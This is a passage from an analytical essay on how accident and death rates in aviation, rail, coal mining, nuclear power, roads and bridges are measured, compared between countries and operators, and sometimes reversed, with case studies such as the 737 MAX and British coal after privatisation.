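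The trend can also depend on the exposure measure. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% in recent years. That change would reduce core melts per terawatt-hour by more than a third even if each reactor were as likely to melt in a given year as before.

### When use grows as fast as safety improves

All these rates leave out how often accidents happen in the world as a whole. The expected number of accidents in a year, N, is the rate per use, r, multiplied by the amount of use, U:

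N = r × U

If the accident rate halves while use doubles, the number of accidents stays the same. Suppose the world doubled its fleet of 440 reactors to 880 and halved the core melt rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. People living near any one reactor would face half the risk from it, but the world would still expect a core melt every 11 years, and the chance of at least one in a decade would still be 59%.

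When the number of flights grows, the accident rate has to fall to keep the yearly number of accidents constant. The last column of this table shows how far it would have had to fall. The flight numbers come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers Western-built jets and a few others.

| Decade | Flights in the first year (millions) | Flights in the last year (millions) | Fall in the rate needed to keep accidents constant |
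|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1975 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 78% |
| 1975–1985 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 26% |
| 1985–1995 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 29% |
| 1995–2005 | 15.8 | 23 | 31% |
| 2005–2015 | 23 | 30.7 | 25% |
| 2015–2025 | 30.7 | 35.2 | 13% |

Between 1965 and 1975, the number of accidents a year would have more than doubled even if the accident rate had halved. Since then, halving the rate every decade would have reduced the number. In Boeing's figures, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 while departures rose by 22%, so the number of fatal accidents fell by about half.

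If the rate falls exponentially at speed β and use grows exponentially at speed g, then

N(t) = N₀ e^((g − β)t)

The number of accidents falls only if β, the annual decline in risk per unit of use, is larger than g, the annual growth in use. Airbus expects passenger traffic to grow by about 3.6% a year in the long run. If the risk per boarding keeps falling by 7% a year, deaths per year will halve about every 19 years, rather than every ten as they would with constant traffic. The cumulative hazard stays finite only if the rate keeps falling faster than use grows, so a falling rate alone is not enough.

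In French coal mines, growth in the workforce offset safety gains for about 15 years. Accidents killed 169 miners in 1885 and about as many per year at the turn of the century, when the workforce was two thirds larger. Deaths per miner had therefore fallen by about 40%.

In a shrinking industry, by contrast, deaths can fall even if the risk to each worker does not. American coal output in 2023 was less than half its 2008 peak, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. production of all types of coal has declined* (2025). MSHA counts 91 deaths in fiscal years 2011–2015 and 50 in 2021–2025, a fall of 45%, but the risk to each miner did not fall.

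Airbus argues that accident rates are more relevant than yearly counts for analysing trends. That is true for judging whether flying is getting safer, but not for estimating how often planes will crash.

### Choosing a measure in advance

Anyone who chooses a measure after seeing the data can usually find one that supports their case. In IATA's figures, the accident rate for airlines fell by 7% from 2024 to 2025, but fatal accidents per flight rose by 12%, deaths on board per flight rose by 58%, and the fatality risk, which ignores the size of the aircraft, nearly tripled. All four figures are correct, so an airline could cite the first and its critics any of the others.

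The best way to avoid a misleading measure is to decide first whose risk matters. A passenger about to board a plane needs the risk per boarding. Barnett prefers this measure for that reason and calls it the most "defensible" statistic, according to MIT News. Someone choosing between a plane and a train needs the risk of the whole journey by each. Risk per kilometre is a fair guide for the train, but counting flights is better for the plane.

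A regulator needs a rate per operation, such as per flight, per train-kilometre or per hour worked, because a yearly count also changes with traffic. But a society that wants no failures needs the expected number of failures per calendar year across every plant or vehicle in use. A low rate per operation may not keep that number low if use is growing quickly.

The next test is whether doubling the exposure would roughly double the accidents if safety stayed the same. The number of flights passes this test much better than kilometres flown. Another test is whether something could increase the exposure measure without making anyone safer, as when each miner produces more coal or each train carries more passengers. The dam failures in an earlier section are another example, because the failure rate per dam-year falls as the average dam gets older.

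The definition of an accident has to stay the same too. IATA counts an event as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and it hasn't adjusted the dollar threshold for inflation since 2005. Less serious damage therefore now counts as an accident, which makes the improvement in the accident rate look smaller than it was.

Sometimes two measures pass all these tests and still give different results. Crouch and Wilson advise giving the decision-maker both. Laird replies that an analyst may not think of every relevant measure, and that choosing among them is partly a moral decision about whose risk counts. He is right that statistics can't settle that, but publishing both results at least lets readers see that they differ.

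The conclusion is much stronger when the measures agree. The death rate in American coal mining has been flat since about 2011 per miner, per hour worked and per ton, so the choice of measure does not explain the plateau.

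## Differences between countries and operators using the same technology

Airlines almost everywhere fly aircraft from the same few manufacturers, but their safety records differ widely. In 2018–2022, passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as passengers in the safest group. That gap is nearly as large as the 39-fold fall in worldwide risk since 1968–1977. Equipment explains some of it, since airlines in poorer countries fly more old aircraft and turboprops into airports with fewer landing aids. But the size of the gap suggests that safety depends heavily on the people and institutions that run the technology.

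### Barnett's three groups of countries

Barnett compares countries rather than airlines because governments set the important safety rules for airlines and airports, according to MIT News. His lowest-risk group includes the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, Canada and Australia. The intermediate group includes Brazil, India, South Korea and Turkey, and all other countries are in the higher-risk group. The last figure in the 2018–2022 column is calculated from the 36.5-fold gap that MIT News reports.

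| Group | Death risk per boarding, 2008–2017 | Death risk per boarding, 2018–2022 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 1 in 33.1 million | about 1 in 80 million | 2.4 times |
| Intermediate | 1 in 7.4 million | about 1 in 80 million | 11 times |
| Higher risk | 1 in 1.2 million | about 1 in 2.2 million | 1.8 times |

The gap between the top and bottom groups has narrowed in absolute terms but widened in relative terms. The difference in risk shrank from 0.80 to 0.44 deaths per million boardings. The ratio grew from 28 to 36.5, so the higher-risk countries are improving but not catching up proportionally. If risk declines by 7% a year, this means their lag grew from 46 to 50 years.

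The ratio depends partly on how Barnett groups the countries. In *Airline Safety* (2019), Barnett first used his traditional groups for 2008–2017 and found a 22-fold gap between the top and bottom groups. China's risk was 1 in 79.6 million and no passengers died on Eastern European airlines, so he then moved both into the lowest-risk group. The gap grew to 28-fold, although the flights and crashes were the same, because removing these safer countries raised the average risk of the bottom group.

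The intermediate group seems to have caught up completely, probably mostly through luck. Apart from the China Eastern crash, only 30 passengers died in the two safer groups together in 2018–2022, so the intermediate group had at most 30 deaths. One more crash with 150 deaths would have made its risk at least six times as high. Two later crashes in this group's countries, at Muan and Ahmedabad, killed more than 400 people on board within six months.

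A country's average is also a poor guide to its individual airlines. *How Safe Is It To Fly?* (Barnett, 2019) looked at flights between cities in traditional first-world countries and cities elsewhere from 2000 to 2015. First-world airlines are usually safer, but on these routes their death risk per flight was 1 in 2 million, compared with 1 in 2.5 million for other airlines. Perhaps much of the danger comes from the airports, air traffic control and terrain at the less developed end of the route, which affect every airline that flies there. Or perhaps only the best airlines from poorer countries fly these routes. There were probably too few crashes to tell which explanation is right.

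### Railways within the European Union

Death rates also vary widely between European railways, but most of the difference has little to do with how safely they run trains. EU Reporter gives 2023 rates of 2.5 deaths per 1,000 kilometres of track for the whole EU, 22.3 for Greece, 10.2 for Slovakia and 0.6 for Finland. Most of the Greek deaths happened in a single collision at Tempi that killed 57 people. Track length is also a questionable measure of exposure, because a busy line is more dangerous to cross than a quiet one.

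In 2024, 750 people died on EU railways, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU railway fatalities fall 10.8 per cent to 750 deaths* (2025). Most were again trespassers and level-crossing users (91%), while about 16 (2.1%) were passengers. Railway News' *EU Railway Fatalities Drop* reports 163 deaths in Poland and 142 in Germany. Since German railways run roughly four times as many train-kilometres, Poland's death rate per train-kilometre was between four and five times as high. But a country can have a high rate because it has many unfenced tracks and crossings without barriers, even if its signalling and drivers are excellent.

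The same problem affects comparisons outside Europe. The *Rail Safety Report* from ONRSR, the Australian rail regulator, gives 0.032 deaths per million train-kilometres in Great Britain in 2023–24 and 1.079 in the United States, excluding suicides. American trains are often very long freight trains that pass many open crossings, so this 34-fold gap is a poor measure of the difference in risk to people on board.

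Fatal collisions and derailments are a better test of the railways themselves, but they are rare. Evans found statistically significant differences between European countries in both the rates and the trends, according to PACTS, although the estimates for many individual countries are very uncertain. In his estimates for 2016, Ireland and Sweden came first and the United Kingdom third. PACTS notes that Ireland had had no fatal train accident since 1991. But Irish trains run only roughly 16 million kilometres a year, so 25 years without a fatal accident cover just 0.4 billion train-kilometres. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 7.5 per billion, several times the European average, so Ireland's record is compatible with either an outstanding railway or a rather poor one.

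EU law aims to reduce these differences. ERA's *Common Safety Method on Common Safety Targets* describes rules meant to keep safety from getting worse in any member state and, in the longer term, to bring national records closer together. Agence Europe's *Common safety methods and innovation will make rail sector safer and greener* reports that major differences remain.

### Coal mining in China and the United States

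China has reduced coal mining deaths much faster than the United States ever did, if its official figures are right. *Will Britain's coal mines soon be more deadly than China's?* (O'Neill, 2011) reports 6,995 deaths in 2002 and 2,433 in 2010, a fall of 12% a year while coal production was growing quickly. China had more than 4 million miners, so the 2010 rate was at most 61 deaths per 100,000. If the workforce was about as large in 2002, the rate then was about 175. The American average for 2001–2010 was 27.

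The official number of deaths in Chinese coal mines later fell much further, to 333 in 2018. If the industry employed three to four million people by then, the death rate was 8 to 11 per 100,000 workers, below the American average of 14 for 2011–2020. Chinese mining still killed four to five times as many people per ton of coal as American mining, because each American miner produces much more.

O'Neill warns that the Chinese figures may be unreliable. A mine owner who expects a fine or closure after an accident has a reason to hide it, and stricter enforcement strengthens that reason. But concealment can't plausibly explain the whole decline. For there to have been no improvement, officials would have had to miss 65% of the deaths in 2010 and 95% in 2018, even if the 2002 count was complete. The comparison with the United States is much less secure, because the Chinese rate would be above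 the American one if officials had missed half the deaths in 2018.

Part of China's improvement came from getting rid of its worst mines. Dave Feickert, a safety adviser in China whom O'Neill interviewed, said that the government had closed about 20,000 small private mines or merged them into large state-owned ones, and that more than 10,000 remained, with primitive technology and poor safety practices. Some of the newer large mines had never had a death.

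Closures alone could have had a large effect. Suppose that small mines employ half of all miners and are five times as dangerous as large ones. If everyone working in small mines moved to large ones, the overall death rate would fall by two thirds, about as much as Chinese deaths fell between 2002 and 2010, without any mine becoming safer. The real numbers are unknown, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible.

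The mines in this comparison use different technology. Small Chinese mines lacked modern equipment, and most American coal comes from surface mines, which are safer. Two American studies come closer to isolating the effect of the operator.

### Nuclear reactors sold to private companies

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned American nuclear reactors and charged prices based on their costs. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

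Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years:

effect = (sold after − sold before) − (unsold after − unsold before)

If unplanned shutdowns fell from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer shutdown. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of nationwide trends and permanent differences between plants. It assumes that without the sales both groups would have changed by the same amount.

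Hausman found that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell after the sales, relative to the unsold reactors. She describes these safety estimates as noisy, because unsafe events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points of their capacity. Hausman suggests that safety and output improved for the same reason: a company that sells power at market prices loses a lot of money whenever its reactor is shut down.

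The improvement after reactors were sold to private owners may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. An effect that depends on two years is weak evidence that private owners run reactors more safely. The more cautious conclusion is that the sales didn't cause a large increase in the events the studies measured.

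Neither study provides much evidence about core melts. Fifty reactors running for ten years produce 500 reactor-years, and at the historical rate of one melt per 5,000 reactor-years, only 0.1 melts would be expected. Even if the sales had made a melt five times as likely, there would probably have been none. Hausman also stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

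### Union and non-union coal mines

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared deaths and injuries per hour worked in union and non-union mines, using data from 2,645 American underground bituminous coal mines between 1993 and 2010. She controlled for each mine's size, age, productivity, location, past injuries and penalties, and whether it used longwall mining, in which a machine cuts coal along a wide face.

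Union mines had 65% fewer deaths than similar non-union mines, with a 95% interval from 29% to 83%. The interval is wide because only 75 of the 353 deaths happened in union mines. Even without the controls, Morantz's figures imply roughly 27 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers a year in union mines and 56 in non-union mines. Union mines also had 24% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, with a 95% interval from 14% to 32%.

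Less serious injuries showed the opposite pattern. Union mines reported 35% more non-traumatic injuries, such as strains, probably because their miners were less afraid to report them. A company or regulator that judged mines by total injuries would have concluded that union mines were more dangerous.

It is harder to show that the unions caused the difference in deaths, because Morantz couldn't observe miners' experience or pay, or how profitable each mine was. She argues that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case the true benefit is larger than her estimate. But careless owners may be better at keeping unions out, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

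Comparing the same mine before and after it gains or loses a union reduces this problem. Among the 164 mines that changed status, deaths were 62% lower in the union years, almost the same reduction as in the main analysis. Traumatic injuries were only 10% lower, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Morantz gives these results little weight because more than half of the changes came at about the same time as another major disruption, such as a new owner or a collapse in production.

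The safety benefit of a union also depended on the size of the mine and the period. It was largest in the biggest mines, and there was no clear reduction in traumatic injuries in the smaller half of mines. From 1993 to 1998 traumatic injuries were only 8% lower in union mines, which chance could explain, but they were more than 30% lower after that. Most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no benefit. Morantz favors the explanation that the union needed years to train members who could inspect mines and use their legal rights effectively. If so, a safety institution can exist for decades before it becomes useful.

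### Two readings of the spread

On an optimistic reading, the best operators show what everyone else will eventually achieve. China is the strongest evidence. Its airlines moved into the safest group, and its coal mining deaths fell so far that even heavy underreporting can't explain the decline. Eastern European airlines caught up too. The higher-risk countries in Barnett's study are about as safe as the safest countries were 40 to 50 years earlier, so they seem to be following the same path decades later.

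On a more pessimistic reading, low accident rates depend on regulators, trained staff and workers who can report danger, and these protections can weaken. The ratio between Barnett's top and bottom groups hasn't shrunk even though airlines everywhere can buy modern aircraft, which supports this reading. Barnett calls it "troubling" that less developed countries did not narrow the gap despite having more room for improvement. Morantz's results and the early failures of new dams in low-income countries also fit.

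On both readings, equipment alone isn't enough, and catching up may consist largely of building the institutions central to the pessimistic reading. The readings differ on whether a low rate would last if those institutions weakened. Comparing countries can't settle that, because a country that never had a strong regulator isn't the same as one that had one and lost it.

In the United States, the share of underground bituminous coal mines with a union fell from 18.4% in 1993 to 8.9% in 2010, yet the death rate for all coal miners was lower in the 2000s than in the 1990s and halved again in the 2010s. The decline of unions, one of the industry's safety institutions, didn't reverse the fall in deaths, perhaps because federal inspectors remained and spent more time in the mines. The reactor sales were similar in that the owners changed but the regulator stayed. Neither case shows what happens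 when the regulator weakens, and British coal mines after privatisation are a less reassuring example.

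## When a decline reverses

A reversal is a sustained rise in an accident rate that had been falling, larger than chance can explain. A run of bad luck, a new definition or better record-keeping can easily look like one. A rise should therefore pass four checks before anyone calls it a reversal:

1. The rate itself went up. If it only stopped falling, that is a plateau.
2. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even if someone picked the period because it was bad.
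3. The definition of an accident didn't change, and neither did the completeness of the records.
4. The rise lasted for years, or continued after people first noticed it.

The second check is to multiply the old rate by the exposure in the suspicious period, which gives the expected number of accidents or deaths. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance of seeing at least as many as actually happened. If the analyst could have picked any of m periods, the chance that at least one of them looks this bad is up to m times as high.

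British coal figures in Hansard show why the third check matters. The serious injury rate rose by 66% in 1981 and by 64% in 1986–87, in each case because new reporting rules had just taken effect. The fatal injury rate, which is much harder to distort, fell both times.

The rise in American coal mining deaths before 1969 passes these checks. The early failures of dams built after 2000 might be a reversal, but there is too little evidence to tell. The airline crashes of 2024 and 2025 fail the second check.

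### British coal after privatisation

Britain privatised its coal mines at the end of 1994. According to Dave Feickert, the safety adviser in O'Neill's article, the death rate had fallen to 10 per 100,000 miners by the late 1980s. In the five years to March 2011, the rate was 42.9.

The first figure is roughly right. Hansard (1993) gives the rate per shift at British Coal for each year from 1985–86 to 1992–93. If each miner worked about 225 shifts a year, the yearly rate averages 12 per 100,000, but single years range from 2 to 18.

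The second figure is based on 12 deaths over five years. O'Neill reports five in coal mines in 2006/07, and HSE's *Mining statistics* lists two, one, three and one (provisional) in underground mines of all kinds for the last four of the five years. Twelve deaths at a rate of 42.9 imply about 28,000 miner-years, or an average of 5,600 miners. O'Neill's article also gives a rate that implies only about 4,000 miners, which would make the rise even steeper. The Poisson results below use the larger workforce.

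| Assumed true rate per 100,000 | Expected deaths in five years | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Feickert's figure) | 2.8 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 12 (average, 1985–1993) | 3.4 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 18 (worst years, 1985–1993) | 5.0 | 1 in 170 |

HSE, the workplace safety regulator, told O'Neill that in a shrinking industry a few deaths can cause "significant fluctuations year on year". A minister had given Parliament much the same warning (Hansard, 1992). The warning is fair for single years, since one death among 5,600 miners moves the yearly rate by 18 per 100,000, but such fluctuations can't account for the figures from five years taken together.

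A better objection is that the five-year period starts with its worst year. In the six years before it, one miner died according to O'Neill, or three according to the World Socialist Web Site (2011). The eleven years together had 13 to 15 deaths, or 17 to 20 per 100,000 if we assume that 8,000 miners worked in the industry in the earlier years. At the old rate of 12 per 100,000, the chance of at least that many deaths is between 4% and 13%. So over the longer period, the evidence that private mines were more dangerous than state-owned ones is fairly weak.

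The evidence that something got worse around 2006 is much stronger. If the risk had been constant over the eleven years, the chance that at least 12 of the 15 deaths would fall in the last five is about 1 in 1,200. Even allowing for the choice of dividing year, that is unlikely to be luck. But the mines were privately owned throughout, so privatisation alone can't be the reason.

When O'Neill pressed HSE, it conceded that the deterioration was "pronounced and of concern". It estimated that the rate had last been in that range in the early 1960s, when it was 46. At the time, HSE was also saying on its website that the number of miners killed or seriously injured had gradually declined. The number could fall while the rate rose because the industry had shrunk so much. HSE's table shows major injuries falling slightly, from 49 in 2007/08 to 43 in each of the next two years, so the deterioration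 is visible only in the deaths.

The first step in the regulator's plan, published in March 2011, was for companies to assess their own safety. That September, water broke into the Gleision mine in South Wales and drowned four men, and a roof fall killed another man at Kellingley in Yorkshire. In December, according to Hazards' *Green energy can still make safe choices* (2011), HSE's board agreed that it needed a paper on its mines strategy.

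These five deaths came after the period in the table, so they are independent evidence that the rise was real. But Roberts and colleagues count only seven deaths in all of the 2010s, which leaves two for the rest of the decade. The last deep coal mine closed in 2015, before anyone could tell whether the higher rate would have lasted.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

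The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of the two on each flight.

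On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was climbing normally. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released them. The bad reading also set off alarms, including a false stall warning, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several contradictory signals.

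Certification missed the danger partly because the design changed. The first version of MCAS activated only when two independent measurements, angle of attack and g-force, were both high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. To make it work at low speeds too, where the g-force stays low, Boeing later dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could then trigger MCAS, and each activation could move the tail about four times as far.

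Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command within seconds and correct it, but didn't test how they would respond with all the other alarms sounding. The American regulator, the FAA, had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees, and some of its own specialists didn't know how powerful the final version of MCAS was. Airline pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

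After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the unmodified fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The MAX had made roughly 650,000 flights by then. At the previous 737 generation's rate of 0.16 losses per million departures, the expected number of crashes is 0.1, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 200. Airlines have introduced perhaps ten major new jet models in recent decades, so the chance that at least one would start this badly is closer to 1 in 20. These odds alone suggest a reversal rather than bad luck. The Poisson calculation treats the two crashes as unrelated, but investigators could see that one fault had caused both, which settles the question.

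The decline did not reverse for aviation as a whole. The two crashes killed 330 passengers, about a third of all passenger deaths worldwide in 2018–2022, yet Barnett's series for those years is still almost exactly on its long-run trend. An industry's average can keep improving even when one new product is many times as dangerous as the one it replaces.

### American road deaths

The second check is easy for American road deaths because there are so many of them. About 36,000 people died in 2019, and chance would change a number of that size by about half a per cent. The table uses *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The last column is calculated from the other two.

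| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles driven (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 | 3.03 |
| 2016 | 37,806 | 1.19 | 3.18 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 | 3.28 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 | 3.13 |
| 2022 | 42,721 | 1.34 | 3.19 |
| 2023 | 41,025 | 1.26 | 3.26 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 | 3.30 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 | 3.33 |

The rate rose by 21% in 2020, during the pandemic, and by another 3% in 2021. Better reporting can explain little of the rise, because NHTSA counts everyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The rate stayed above its 2019 level of 1.11 for five years. If it had remained at that level, about 30,000 fewer people would have died between 2020 and 2024. This is the clearest reversal of the four episodes.

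The apparent timing of the reversal depends on the measure. US road deaths rose by only 7% in 2020 because Americans drove 11% less, but deaths per mile rose much more. Most of the increase in total deaths came in 2021, when traffic returned.

The rise may well have started because empty roads let people drive faster, but that popular explanation can't account for all of it. By 2021 Americans were driving 96% as much as in 2019, and the rate was higher than in 2020. Many drivers seem to have kept their new habits when the roads filled up.

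The rate has since come down again. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.05 a year earlier. The rate in the first half of 2014 was about 1.01, so American roads are about as deadly per mile as they were twelve years ago. A smaller rise between 2014 and 2016 had already undone some progress before the pandemic.

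### A major bridge failure every thirty years?

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that a series of large metal bridges had failed at intervals of 28 to 33 years. The Dee Bridge in England failed in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State in 1940. In 1970 two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne.

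They attribute this to engineers extending each type of bridge beyond their experience with it. After a design succeeds, engineers make it longer and lighter, and an effect that was unimportant in the early examples becomes critical. By then the people who understood the limits of the method may have retired.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this pattern best. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* describes how 19th-century engineers knew that wind could destroy suspension bridges, so they stiffened the decks. That worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and left the stiffening out. The deck at Tacoma weighed under 9 tonnes per metre, compared with 46 for the George Washington Bridge, and was less than half as wide relative to its length. Several similar bridges had already swayed in the wind before Tacoma Narrows fell in a wind of 68 km/h.

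The Tay Bridge fits the theory less well. Henry Petroski, the engineer who popularised the theory, writes in American Scientist (2004) that none of the bridge's spans exceeded what engineers had built before. The head of the inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", which sounds more like ordinary poor work than a new kind of behaviour.

The thirty-year interval is much less convincing than the explanation. Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, according to Brady, and the pattern consists of a handful of them. How surprising it is depends on how many others could have counted as major failures. If major failures happened at random, with an average of 20 between 1840 and 1975, the expected number of five-failure sequences with every gap between 28 and 33 years would be about 1.2, so finding one would be unremarkable. With an average of 10, the expected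 number would be about 0.04, and finding one would be surprising. Nobody fixed the criteria for a major failure in advance, so there is no way to choose between these figures. Sibly and Walker would presumably also have noticed a regular interval of 20 or 40 years, which gives more ways for a pattern to appear by chance. They offered the timing only as a point for discussion.

Petroski also made a prediction, which is a better test. In the early 1990s he suggested that a large cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers, would fail around 2000, but no such bridge collapsed. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* recorded the prediction at the time.

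Petroski then counted two footbridges instead, the Solferino in Paris (1999) and the Millennium Bridge in London (2000). Both swayed alarmingly when they opened. People push sideways a little with each step, and when the decks began to move, walkers matched their steps to the movement to keep their balance, which increased it. The swaying is a good example of a neglected effect becoming critical. But neither bridge fell, nobody died, and neither was the type of bridge he had named.

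Petroski treats later collapses just as flexibly. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover that it "might still be in the range". He later excluded it because the cause was undersized steel plates. A cable-stayed bridge in Genoa collapsed in 2018 and killed 43 people, but it was about 50 years old and its stays had corroded, so it doesn't fit the theory either. Petroski again names cable-stayed bridges as the most likely candidate for about 2030. The theory's criteria are loose enough to include a swaying footbridge and exclude Minneapolis, so some event around that date will probably fit them.

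The pattern also fails the first check, because five failures without a count of the bridges in use aren't a rate and can't show that bridges ever became more dangerous. The idea that engineers keep extending a successful design until it fails may still be right.

### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

Two theories try to explain more generally why safety decays after long success. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen 1997) describes an organisation's way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, the staff can't cope with the work if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the point towards the accident boundary, while safety campaigns push it back.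 People keep trying small variations in how they work, so one of these variations may eventually cross the accident boundary.

This can happen without anyone acting recklessly. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments handled passenger numbers, timetables, cargo, harbours and the ship's design. Each saved time or money in a way that looked reasonable from its own position, but none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

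The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings were designed to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets without being damaged. According to an account in Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, when damage first appeared, engineers fixed what they thought was the problem and judged the risk acceptable. When it appeared again, they found another explanation, and after enough safe flights a damaged seal seemed normal.

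The mistake was partly statistical, because the engineers treated a short clean record as strong evidence that the flaw was harmless. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster show only that the risk is probably below about 1 in 8 per flight.

The theories fit some of the four episodes better than others. In British coal mining, HSE used to inspect a mine before and after it switched to roof bolts, but by 2011 the manager only had to notify the inspector. Feickert also blamed less vigilant practice and weaker unions. UK Coal, the largest operator, had lost more than £250 million in three years. This looks like Rasmussen's drift, although Feickert had worked for the miners' union and was not a neutral observer. MCAS's growth from a minor aid into a powerful one also fits, since each change had a sensible reason. The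 theories explain much less of what happened on American roads, where millions of separate drivers changed their behaviour within months.

The main objection is that this evidence relies on hindsight. Rasmussen's cases, which also include Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, are all disasters. Investigators will nearly always find cost pressure and ignored warnings after a disaster. If they would find the same in nine out of ten companies that never had an accident, these signs do little to predict accidents. Reiman and Rollenhagen make the related point that people tend to explain a major accident as fitting the safety theory they already hold. A theory that can be made to fit every accident is very hard to refute.

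*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's theory into a computer simulation, in which the organisation drifted towards the boundary as he had described. So the mechanism is coherent, but a simulation built from his assumptions can't show how often real organisations drift this way.

A proper test would look at many companies, record signs of drift such as overdue maintenance, waived rules and cancelled inspections, and then track which companies later had accidents. Boden's finding that inspections reduced fatal accidents in American mines is some indirect support, since he didn't start from a list of disasters. It suggests that outside pressure holds the accident rate down, and that the rate could rise again if the pressure eased.

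## Whether the declines follow learning curves, and where they level off

The accident rates in the earlier sections took from nine to more than fifty years to halve. The table lists them and adds British roads, where deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres fell from about 100 in 1950 to about five some sixty years later, according to The Conversation's *Planes, trains and automobiles*.

| Case | Period | Average fall per year | Halving time | Shape | Plateau |
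|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train accidents, Britain | 1967–2019 | 7.4% | 9 years | Roughly exponential | None clear |
| Airline passengers, world | 1968–2022 | 7% | 10 years | Roughly exponential | None clear |
| Train accidents, Europe | 1990–2019 | 5.6% | 12 years | Roughly exponential | None clear |
| Oil and gas workers | 1985–2024 | At least 5.7% | 12 years or less | Irregular | None clear |
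| Road deaths, Britain | 1950 to about 2010 | 5% | 14 years | Only two data points | Unknown |
| Coal miners, US | 1960s–2010s | 5% | 14 years | Steepest in the 1970s | Since about 2011 |
| Workers, Britain | 1900–2026 | 3.3% | 20 years | Speeding up until the 2010s | Slower since about 2014 |
| Workers, US | 1913–2018 | 2.7% | 25 years | Only two data points | Since about 2009 |
| Large dams | 1901–2018 | 2.5% | 27 years | Uneven | Possible since 2000 |
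| Nuclear accidents, all sizes | 1963–2010 | 2% | 35 years | Uncertain | Costly events since Chernobyl |
| Coal miners, US | 1900s–1960s | 1.2% | 56 years | Uneven | 1950s and 1960s |

Plateaus are clearest where deaths are most common, partly because a flat decade is easier to detect there. Europe's railways have about four fatal collisions and derailments a year, so a plateau there could easily go unnoticed.

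To judge whether a plateau is a floor or only a pause, it helps to know why accident rates fall at all.

### Three models of the decline

Around 1990 Siem Oppe modelled road deaths with two curves, which the road safety researcher Elvik describes. Traffic follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at a saturation level, and deaths per vehicle-kilometre fall by the same percentage every year. If traffic V has the saturation level V_max and an initial growth rate a, it grows each year by a(1 − V/V_max). Total deaths rise while traffic grows faster than the death rate falls, and they peak when

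V/V_max = 1 − β/a

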